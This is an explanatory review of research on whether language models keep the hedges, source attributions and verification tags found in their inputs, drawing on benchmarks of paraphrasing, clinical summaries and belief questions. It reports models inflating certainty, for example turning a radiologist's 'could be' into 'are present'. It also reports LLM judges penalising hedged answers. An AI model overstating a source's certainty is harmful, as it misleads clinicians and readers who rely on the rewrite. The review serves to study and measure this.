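# Do language models use the uncertainty stated in their inputs?

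## What would it mean for a model to use a stated uncertainty marker?

People use large language models to summarize documents, rewrite them and answer questions from them, and many of those documents indicate how far to trust their claims. For example, a newspaper may attribute a claim to an unnamed official, or a fact-checking site may put "unverified" beside a rumour. An uncertainty marker is any such wording or label in a model's input. Many studies test whether models can recognize when they are likely to be wrong themselves. Taking account of doubts that somebody else has written into a text is a separate ability, and a model could have either one without the other.

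Suppose a model reads in a document that a bridge "may have closed on 4 March, according to an unverified post". When someone asks about the bridge, the model replies that it closed on 4 March. A check for invented facts would pass this reply, because the bridge and the date both match the document. But the reply states the claim more firmly than the source did, which is called certainty inflation. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from medicine. A radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible causes of extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to the disease outright. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested as a possibility.

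A single reply of this sort does not show why the model left out the word "may". The model could have failed to register the word, or registered it and dropped it for brevity. It could also have had other good evidence that the bridge closed that day, in which case the omission might not be an error.

### Kinds of marker

The bridge sentence contains three kinds of marker. "May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. "According to a post" is a provenance flag, which gives the claim's origin. "Unverified" is a verification tag, which shows whether the claim has been checked. The sentence has no stated reliability, which is a declared accuracy for the source, such as "this account has been right about 70% of past closures".

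Hedges are the most varied uncertainty markers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists modal verbs ("might"), adverbs and adjectives of probability ("probably", "unlikely"), verbs such as "appear" and set phrases such as "it can be argued that". Some words that sound uncertain don't cast doubt on a claim. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) separates "It may be raining", where the speaker lacks knowledge, from "If it rains, we'll stay in", which only sets a condition. It puts "He believes that the Earth is flat" in a category of its own, because the sentence reports a belief without showing whether the writer shares it.

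Provenance flags can raise trust as well as lower it. Adding "according to the highways authority", for example, would make the bridge claim stronger. The flags can also be structured data instead of prose. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), claims pass through a chain of five models, and each model returns the claim in a data record with provenance fields. A verification tag is independent of provenance, because somebody may later confirm an anonymous post, and a ministry's statement may go unchecked for weeks.

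Stated reliability is the most convenient kind of uncertainty marker for an experimenter because, under some assumptions about how the source errs, Bayes' rule converts it into an exact amount of evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) put sentences such as "This source has been correct on {p}% of previous questions" into their prompts and varied the number.

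The word "may" doesn't stand for an exact probability. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that everyday concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make them fuzzier or less fuzzy, as Terranova, Birch and Ross recount in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). They asked crowdworkers in seven languages to read hedged answers from an AI and give lower and upper bounds for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was. In English, the two bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Japanese annotators gave the most confident phrasings lower values than annotators in any of the other six languages did. So it makes little sense to require a model to read "may" as 40%, but we can require it to treat "may have closed" as weaker than "closed".

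### What the input states, what the model believes, what the output expresses

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the certainty that the input states through its markers, the model's own confidence (the probability it gives an answer when the marked text is absent), and the certainty that the output expresses.

Researchers can measure a model's own confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, counting how often it gives the same answer over repeated runs, or asking it for a number. Terranova and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, the assigned probabilities matched accuracy best and the requested numbers matched it worst. A finding that a model "followed its own confidence" therefore depends somewhat on how the experimenter measured that confidence.

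Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, whoever wrote it, and even an unhedged statement has some level of it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* lists some sentences with the certainty scores, from 0 to 100, that five people gave them. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" scored between 45 and 65. A plain statement that a meeting happened in South Carolina scored between 70 and 85, and a sentence that began "I'm positive" scored between 85 and 95. These are single sentences on unrelated matters, so the gaps are only illustrative, but they suggest that when a model drops a "may", readers take the remaining sentence as fairly confident.

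Much of the literature on honest uncertainty deals with only two of the three quantities. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call for "faithful uncertainty", meaning that a model's wording should match its intrinsic uncertainty, roughly how likely it would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is a sensible goal, but a model could meet it while ignoring every marker. For example, it could read the unverified post, become highly confident that the bridge closed, and report the closure without hedging. Its wording would match its confidence, even though the word "unverified" affected neither.

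To find out which signal drives an output, one has to test cases where the signals conflict. In the table below, a strong marker gives good reason for trust and a weak marker gives little.

| | Strong marker ("confirmed by the highways authority") | Weak marker ("according to an unverified post") |
|---|---|---|
| High own confidence in the claim | Firm output, whichever signal the model follows | Doubtful output if it follows the marker; firm output if it follows its own confidence |
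| Low own confidence in the claim | Firm output if it follows the marker; doubtful output if it follows its own confidence | Doubtful output, whichever signal the model follows |

When a stated uncertainty marker agrees with the model's own confidence in a claim, a model that uses the marker and one that relies only on its own confidence should give the same output. A test set that pairs famous facts with reputable sources and obscure rumours with dubious ones contains only such cases, so a model could score perfectly without using the markers. To tell the two apart, a test needs cases where the marker and the model's confidence disagree, such as a famous fact from a dubious source.

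The bridge reply does not fit either hypothesis. Unless the model had independent knowledge of the closure, the case belongs in the bottom right cell, where both signals give reason for doubt, yet the output was firm. The model seems to have accepted the claim merely because it was in the input. This is called adoption, which occurs when a model gives the answer that a text in its input supports, though it would otherwise have answered differently. Adoption is often correct. But a model that adopts everything will appear to follow the marker whenever the marker is strong, and to rely on its own knowledge whenever that knowledge agrees with the text. An experimenter therefore needs both mixed cells, because a model that adopts everything is firm in both, while a model that follows only one of the signals is firm in one and doubtful in the other.

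### Why good calibration does not settle the matter

A model can be well calibrated overall and still ignore uncertainty markers. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that ignored markers would be overconfident about doubtful claims, but calibration is an average over all answers, so underconfidence about other claims could offset this. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical model whose confidence is systematically too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states. Such a model could still look well calibrated overall.

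Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a case like this in real data. They looked at answers about computer security that a predictor had given a 70% to 80% chance of being correct. Mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor seemed very well calibrated. Then they split the answers by what the model had written in its reasoning. Accuracy was 50.0% where the model had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The groups weren't based on markers in the input, but if they had been claims with and without the tag "unverified", a confidence score calculated without using the tag would have looked almost perfectly calibrated overall.

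Yona and colleagues describe an even simpler case. A model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence contains no information about which answers to believe.

A better test is to check calibration separately for flagged and unflagged claims. (Calibration within each of a chosen set of groups is called multicalibration.) Passing this test still doesn't show that the model used the flags. Claims tagged "unverified" may well be strange, and a model that assigns lower confidence to strange claims would do so even without the tag. Showing that the model used the marker requires keeping the claim fixed and changing only the marker.

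### Recognizing, weighing and carrying over

"Using" a marker involves at least three abilities. A model can recognize the marker and correctly answer a question about how well supported the document's claim about the bridge is. It can use the marker to decide how much to rely on the claim, for example when someone asks whether to plan a drive over the bridge on 5 March. And it can include the marker in its output, so that someone who reads only the summary learns that the closure rests on an unverified post.

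Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A model might correctly explain what "unverified" means and then route the driver round the bridge as if the closure were certain. It might copy the phrase "according to an unverified post" into a summary because copying is easy, without the phrase affecting a decision it makes two steps later. Or it might sensibly discount the post and recommend the usual route but never mention the reported closure, leaving the driver no way to check its judgement.

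### What a good model should do

How a model should treat a marker depends on the task. A summary or a paraphrase should keep the certainty of its source. Kolagar and Zarcone count this among the qualities of a good summary, and Belem and colleagues call it epistemic faithfulness. In their formal definition, the certainty of the rewritten text minus the certainty of the original should be zero. A positive result is inflation, which they found to be the more common error in most of the models they tested. A negative result is also an error, since a model that adds "possibly" to a well-supported finding has misreported it. Brevity is a poor reason to drop a marker, because "reportedly" adds only one word to "closed on 4 March".

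A model can use a stated uncertainty marker whatever its own opinion of the claim. If it has excellent grounds to think that the bridge stayed open, it can still summarize the document as written and add a correction in a separate sentence. The summary can honestly pass on a doubt or certainty that the model does not share, because the context makes clear that it is reporting the document's claims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, supports similar reasoning. It asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, but allows it to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the framework is clear from context.

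Answering a question about the world is different, because the person who asks wants the model's best judgement. As Shapira and colleagues say, a useful model takes into account who makes a claim, how good the evidence for it is, and how it fits with the model's existing knowledge. Similarly, Anthropic says that Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

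The standard matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search program finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them, along with any uncertainty markers they contain, to the model's input before it answers. The user may see only the answer, so if the model neither takes a marker into account nor passes it on, the user may never learn that the source was uncertain.

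Weighing evidence is easier to describe in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so an even chance has log-odds of 0, a probability of 90% about 2.2, and a probability of 2% about −3.9. Suppose that a model, before it reads anything, gives a 2% chance that this bridge closed on 4 March, and that an unverified post of this kind is ten times as likely to appear if the bridge closed as if it did not. The post then adds the logarithm of 10, about 2.3, which brings the total to −1.6, or a probability of 17%. A notice from the highways authority might be a thousand times as likely if the bridge had closed. It would add 6.9 instead, for a total of 3.0, or 95%. The figures are invented, but they show why "there is an unconfirmed report of a closure" is a good answer after the post and "it closed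 on 4 March" is a good answer after the notice. The addition is valid only for independent evidence, so ten posts that copy one another should count about as much as one.

By the same arithmetic, a model that is already confident in a claim may answer without repeating a document's hedge. Suppose a document reads "Paris may be the capital of France", and the model treats the unusual phrasing as evidence that halves the odds of the claim being true. If the model's confidence was 99.9%, it falls to 99.8%, and the model should still answer "Paris" without qualification. A summary of the same document should keep the "may". Hedges are often weak evidence against a claim, since people also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Belem and colleagues note that academic convention calls for hedging, and Terranova and colleagues cite research on Japanese speakers who soften statements to avoid sounding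 too assertive.

This makes the question hard to study, because a model that takes the hedge into account but has stronger evidence against it gives the same answer as a model that ignores it. The difference appears only when other evidence is weak enough that the hedge should change the answer. Measuring shifts in log-odds also helps, since a shift that would move 50% to 91% moves 99% only to 99.9%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to measure how far a suggestion from a professor, a friend or a dog moves a model's answers. Real models also may not add evidence in the ideal way. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models gave their prior leanings only 0.20 to 0.65 of full weight once evidence appeared in the prompt.

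Whether a model treated the marker properly doesn't depend on whether the claim later proves true. Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge an update by the support available when the model made it, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes right. Even if the bridge did close on 4 March, a model that had only the post to go on was wrong to say so without expressing uncertainty.

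Some requests fall between summary and judgement. A user who asks "Is the bridge open?" rather than "What does the document say about the bridge?" is asking for the model's certainty rather than the source's. But if a company has instructed the model in its RAG system to answer only from the documents provided, the user will get something closer to a summary, probably without knowing it. In that setting, the model should rarely override a hedge without telling the user, even when it has good reason to think the hedge unnecessary.

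## Can models tell what a marker means when asked?

The simplest test of recognition is to show a model a hedged sentence and ask how sure the speaker is. By 2024, most of the larger models gave answers similar to people's, as long as the models had no prior information about the claim.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, used sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Readers know nothing about Maria's boss, so they have to judge how probable Maria thinks this is from the word "likely". The researchers showed 14 such phrases to 94 people, who answered on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They gave the same task to ten models and scored each answer by the share of people who had picked the same number. Always picking the most popular number would have scored 27.6%. The average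 person scored 17.6%, Gemini 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. However, this scoring favors popular answers, and the words have no exact values. The numbers given by the two smallest models, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), did not rise consistently as the phrases became more confident.

The next test used statements that a reader could check, made from right and wrong answers to easy trivia questions. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement should have made little difference. But the six best models' answers averaged 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. For the word "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller gap. On 400 further statements from school science, every model but the smallest again rated speakers as less sure of false statements, by 5.9 to 17.3 points.

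A small gap is defensible. People are more often confident about true things than about false ones, so when a word is as vague as "possible", the truth of the statement is weak evidence of what the speaker meant by it. Such weak evidence can't justify a gap of 49.5 points. The models seem to have let their own confidence in the claim affect their reading of the speaker's confidence.

### Newer models and probability words

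The models in these results are now out of date. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared their answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to read the other expressions as somewhat more probable than people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. This difference is less of an error than it looks, because the human average combines people who take "possible" to mean almost no chance with people who take it to mean about half.

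Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15.0. Always answering "50" would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B, did worse. Asking for an explanation sometimes made the answers worse. The open model gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

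The study confirms that models can identify roughly what probability words mean. But it presented the words without a speaker or a claim, so it can't show whether newer models' own knowledge still distorts their interpretation of what a speaker meant.

A model that reads a word as people do may still use it differently when writing. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values people assign to 115 expressions and used them to predict which of a model's hedged answers were correct. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. So when one model reads another's "probably", the usual human meaning may be a poor guide to how often the other model is right.

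### "Knows" and "believes"

Someone who writes "The inspector knows that the bridge is closed" is also claiming that the bridge is closed, since nobody can know something false. Linguists call "know" and "realize" factive verbs because they presuppose that the clause after them is true. The verb "believe" is non-factive, so a writer can say "The inspector believes that the bridge is closed" without claiming that it is. A model that treated the two sentences alike would mistake people's opinions for facts.

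*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces the KaBLE benchmark to test this distinction. The benchmark puts 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 question templates, which makes 13,000 questions. Some templates ask whether a statement is true, either on its own or after "I know that" or "I believe that". Others ask about the belief, as in "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is the statement. The correct answer to that question is yes whether or not p is true.

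Models often answered no. Suzgun and colleagues report that the models confirmed, on average, 92.1% of the user's true beliefs but only 54.4% of the false ones. The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. There, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

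The models probably understand the word "believe", because they handled false beliefs much better when the believer was somebody other than the speaker. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the sentence began "I believe that", but their accuracy fell by only 1.6% with "Mary believes that". A model that didn't know what "believes" means should have trouble with both sentences.

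Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, offer a better explanation. The model checks whether the claim is true when the user has asked about their own belief, which the paper calls task confusion. They put the "Do I believe" question to ten open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 18 expressions of belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked the facts in about 43% of answers. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

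That comparison alone could reflect differences between the questions, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For four ordinary expressions of belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain", telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%. Telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from how the models interpreted an odd question. Users rarely ask a model whether they believe what they have just said they believe, so it is reasonable to guess that they want a fact-check. Even when told not to check the facts, however, the models answered 19.3% of these questions incorrectly, although the correct answer was always yes.

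KaBLE's evidence on "know" is harder to interpret. Models accepted true statements 92.1% of the time after "I know that" and 85.7% without it. The difference may come from sensitivity to the fact that "know" presupposes truth, or from a tendency to agree more readily when a user sounds sure. Accuracy on false statements might have separated these explanations, but the benchmark sets no right answer when someone claims to know something false. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models lack a robust grasp of the link between knowledge and truth.

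The strongest models of 2026 may well do better than these. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* left out closed frontier models, and the KaBLE leaderboard covers models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on a related test of tracking what people believe, where GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5. The test gives credit only for getting every variant of a question right. This is fast progress, but the test doesn't involve uncertainty markers.

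### When a marker changes the answer for the wrong reason

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) was the first systematic test of markers in prompts. It predates all of these studies and included no questions about what the markers meant. Models were given trivia questions followed by the beginning of an answer to complete, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". Each question had 50 versions, some with hedges, some with boosters (expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain"), and some with evidentials (provenance flags such as "Wikipedia says").

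The wording greatly affected accuracy. On questions about capital cities, GPT-3 got 14% right after "We realize it's..." and 100% after many other phrases. On a general trivia set, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's..." and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's...". GPT-4 showed the same pattern. Its gaps were smaller than GPT-3's for boosters and factive verbs but not for evidentials, as these average accuracies show.

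| Type of phrase | GPT-3 (davinci) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 46.8% | 82.2% |
| Boosters | 39.2% | 79.3% |
| Non-factive verbs | 46.8% | 82.1% |
| Factive verbs | 34.7% | 77.1% |
| Evidentials | 44.9% | 82.0% |
| No evidential | 43.3% | 79.9% |

The prompts gave the models no evidence to weigh. Each marker came before a blank, which the model filled in with its own claim. The models did better after markers that cited evidence, such as "Wikipedia says", but the prompts included no text from Wikipedia, so better evidence can't explain the gain. They did worse after expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". If they had taken that phrase as a sign that the speaker was well informed, their accuracy should have gone up.

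Numbers in the prompt worked no better. After "I'm 90% sure it's...", GPT-3 was right 57% of the time on the general trivia set. Raising the stated confidence from 90% to 100% lowered the probability of the right answer in 21 of 28 combinations of phrase and dataset.

Zhou and colleagues found a plausible cause in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In the part taken from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers. Phrases such as "It could be" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 in answers. For example, someone asking for help might write "I'm sure it's a simple error" and get the reply "I think this should work". A model trained on such text could learn that a hedge tends to come before a correct answer without learning anything about doubt.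 The researchers also read 100 uses of "100%" and found that only three expressed complete certainty, while many were phrases like "I'm not 100% sure". They did not retrain a model to test whether these patterns in the training text cause the behavior, so the evidence is only correlational.

After a hedge, GPT-3 spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer, as one would expect if the hedge had made it less certain. The effect was small, but it hints that a model can pick up some of a hedge's meaning along with some of its accidental associations.

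### Hedged answers in front of a judge

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and here too a hedge can affect the grade when it shouldn't. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which five models judged whether answers to trivia questions were correct. The judge also saw a reference answer, so it only had to compare the two. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some answers without changing their content.

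Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly, but 47.8% when they were hedged. GPT-4o's rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. The larger Llama-3-70B's rate fell by only 3.0 points, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than of the plain ones. Llama-3-8B was also much better at rejecting wrong answers when they were hedged, which suggests that it treated the hedge itself as a sign of error. Hedging made almost no difference to the accuracy of human judges, who correctly judged 87.3% of the plain answers and 87.0% of the hedged ones, in samples of 100.

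The researchers also had Llama-3-70B choose between answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answer 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when GPT-4o's answers contained hedges. This is worrying because a developer who used such a judge to train a model would reward it for not admitting doubt. But the preference is less clearly a mistake than the first result, because adding "I'm not sure" to an answer about something simple makes it worse in one respect, and the researchers did not ask people to make the same choice.

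All five judges are now old models. They let a marker determine their answers to a question it had no bearing on, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring it.

### Why recognition is weak evidence of use

A correct answer about a marker can come from memory. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. Like people, most of the models rated these sentences as odder than ordinary ones but less odd than contradictions. They also accepted the sentence more often when the speaker was only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet, by 40 points without reasoning and 53 with it. So far, the models seem to have a good understanding of what it means to vouch for a claim.

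Zheng and colleagues then asked each model, in separate queries, what a speaker could say in various situations and which situations could have led to each sentence. The answers were inconsistent. If the speaker had evidence of rain but believed that it was dry, the models answered that she could say only that it was not raining. Yet when given the paradoxical sentence, they accepted that a speaker in that situation might have said it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. These models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about a type of sentence, and a model could learn the definition of "unverified" in the same way.

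Recognizing a marker is a different task from preserving it, and *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of clinical text, tests the two separately. Belem and colleagues describe a case where the wording seems to have followed the model's own beliefs. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages, each saying that scientists thought a claim "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, the headline said that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, the headline said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". When asked, ChatGPT agreed with the first claim and disagreed with the second. Its caution about vaccines may have been good for readers, but someone who saw only the headlines would think that one group of scientists had been much surer than the other.

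## Do hedges survive when a model summarizes or rewrites?

Hedges often do not survive. When models rewrite a text without special instructions, they frequently change how certain it sounds, and most models make it more certain more often than they make it less certain. Published rates range from about 2% to 75%, depending on the kind of text, the task and how small a change the researchers counted.

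In an early attempt to count how many hedges survive, Kolagar and Zarcone had GPT-4 summarize 150 articles from an education news site and a blog about habits, then label the uncertainty markers in both the articles and the summaries. Markers were almost twice as dense in the summaries, which had 632 to the articles' 1,425 but were less than a quarter as long. For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched each marked clause in a summary to the most similar passage in the article. About 67% of the summaries' markers had a marker of the same type in that passage, and these matches amounted to 49% of the markers in the matched passages.

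The figures are rough, because two linguists accepted only 58.8% of GPT-4's first labels, and its accuracy was still about 80% on two new articles after several rounds of correction. They also don't measure whether claims became more certain, because a match required only the same type of marker. A summary that replaced "may" with "probably" would have counted as faithful.

### Measuring a change in certainty

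Belem and colleagues compared the certainty of whole sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of counting words. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites that are more or less certain than their source. It is the sum of the share that are more certain (certainty inflation) and the share that are less certain. These rates measure how often certainty changes, but not by how much.

A sentence's certainty is hard to measure. Belem and colleagues tried existing classifiers, which are small language models trained to score certainty, but these gave high scores to almost any scientific sentence. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore estimated δ directly by asking GPT-5.4 mini which of two texts stated its main finding more confidently.

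A chest X-ray report contains the sentence "There could be tiny pleural effusions", which means that a little fluid may have collected around the lungs. Over repeated paraphrasing, "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present". To score the last version, the judge compares it with the original, without being told which is which, and chooses one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favor the rewrite but one does so only slightly, the weaker answer counts. If the answers contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie. "Are present" should score +1 or +2 on a scale from −2 to +2, and either score counts as one case of inflation. "May be present" is so close to "could be" that the judge should find no clear difference.

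To check the judge, the researchers collected ratings from 129 people on which sentence was more certain in 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge predicted average opinion better than a typical annotator did. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical annotator's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others.

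The judge also flags some changes that did not happen. The researchers tested an early version on sentences whose certainty they had weakened, strengthened or kept the same. It correctly identified the direction for 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones, but it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equal, nine of them toward greater certainty. Some of those pairs may have differed slightly. Even so, a distortion rate of 12% could be mostly false positives, and a much higher rate will include some.

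### How often certainty changes

The main test used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from X-ray reports, half of which the researchers chose because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased both kinds of sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the X-ray sentences for readers without medical training. None of the prompts mentioned certainty. The table gives the share of rewrites in which certainty rose or fell.

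| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both scientific and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific sentences. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often than it raised it.

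Models could strengthen more sentences than they weaken partly because a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of the least and most certain sentences. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the sentences that were already confident. In one paraphrase, for example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

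Shortening explains part of the inflation. Deleting "may" makes a sentence both shorter and firmer, and shorter rewrites inflated certainty more often. But several models still inflated certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original length. A model can make a claim firmer without shortening it by changing a verb, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 turned a sentence about people who "perceived" that advertisements broke the rules into one about people who "identified" violations.

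The headline rates include many small shifts. When only clear differences count, the distortion rate in the news task falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still overstated certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they understated it, so the tendency toward certainty is fairly robust.

Human journalists also strengthen claims. When the same judge compared the scientific sentences with their published news versions, it found a change in 23.9% of pairs, well below the rate for any of the models. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context and were not trying to restate one sentence, but it suggests that the models were not just reproducing the average habits of science journalism.

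Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus 4.7 was only slightly better than Haiku 4.5, at 27.4% compared with 29.1%. These experiments date from spring 2026, so later models may behave differently.

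They also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in all, and compared every version with the original. For scientific sentences, nearly all of the change came in the first rewrite. For X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing, rising for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five, while deflation stayed roughly flat. Inflation can grow this way because each rewrite starts from the previous version. In the effusion example, a model given "may be present" cannot see that the radiologist wrote "could be". X-ray sentences also had about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific ones, which left more for later rewrites to weaken or remove, though the researchers did not test whether this was the cause.

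### What happens to a possible diagnosis

*Possible or Definite?* tests whether models preserve the doubt about a particular diagnosis. It uses 1,200 documents, made up of discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program extracted 9,184 pairs from them, each consisting of a cue, such as "cannot be excluded", and a target, such as "pulmonary embolism". It assigned every pair to one of five levels:

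- certain absent ("no evidence of")
- probable present ("likely")
- possible present ("may represent")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- non-asserted, for conditions that a doctor only plans to check ("rule out")

Three models then wrote either a short handover summary for the next clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. The benchmark's target retained rate is the share of source pairs whose condition appears anywhere in the output. The other rates cover only those pairs. The uncertainty retained rate is the share that keep their original uncertainty level, and the certainty assertion rate is the share that lose their uncertainty cue and become definite statements. Two more rates measure partial shifts toward certainty and shifts away from it.

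The effusion sentence would count as "possible present". Various rewrites would score as follows under these definitions, shown with the expected result from the judge that Belem and colleagues used.

| Rewrite | Clinical benchmark | Certainty distortion |
|---|---|---|
| "Tiny effusions may be present" | Uncertainty retained | Probably none |
| "Tiny effusions are likely" | Partial shift toward certainty | Upward |
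| "Tiny effusions are present" | Certainty assertion | Upward |
| "It is unclear whether there are effusions" | Over-hedging | Probably downward |
| No mention of effusions | Target not retained; left out of the other rates | No pair to compare |

The researchers ran each task with a plain prompt and with a guarded one, in which they told the model to add nothing and not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". With the plain prompt, the models preserved the level of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the conditions they mentioned. The guarded prompt raised the best result to 63%.

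| Model and task | Level retained, plain prompt | Level retained, guarded | Stated as definite, plain prompt | Stated as definite, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
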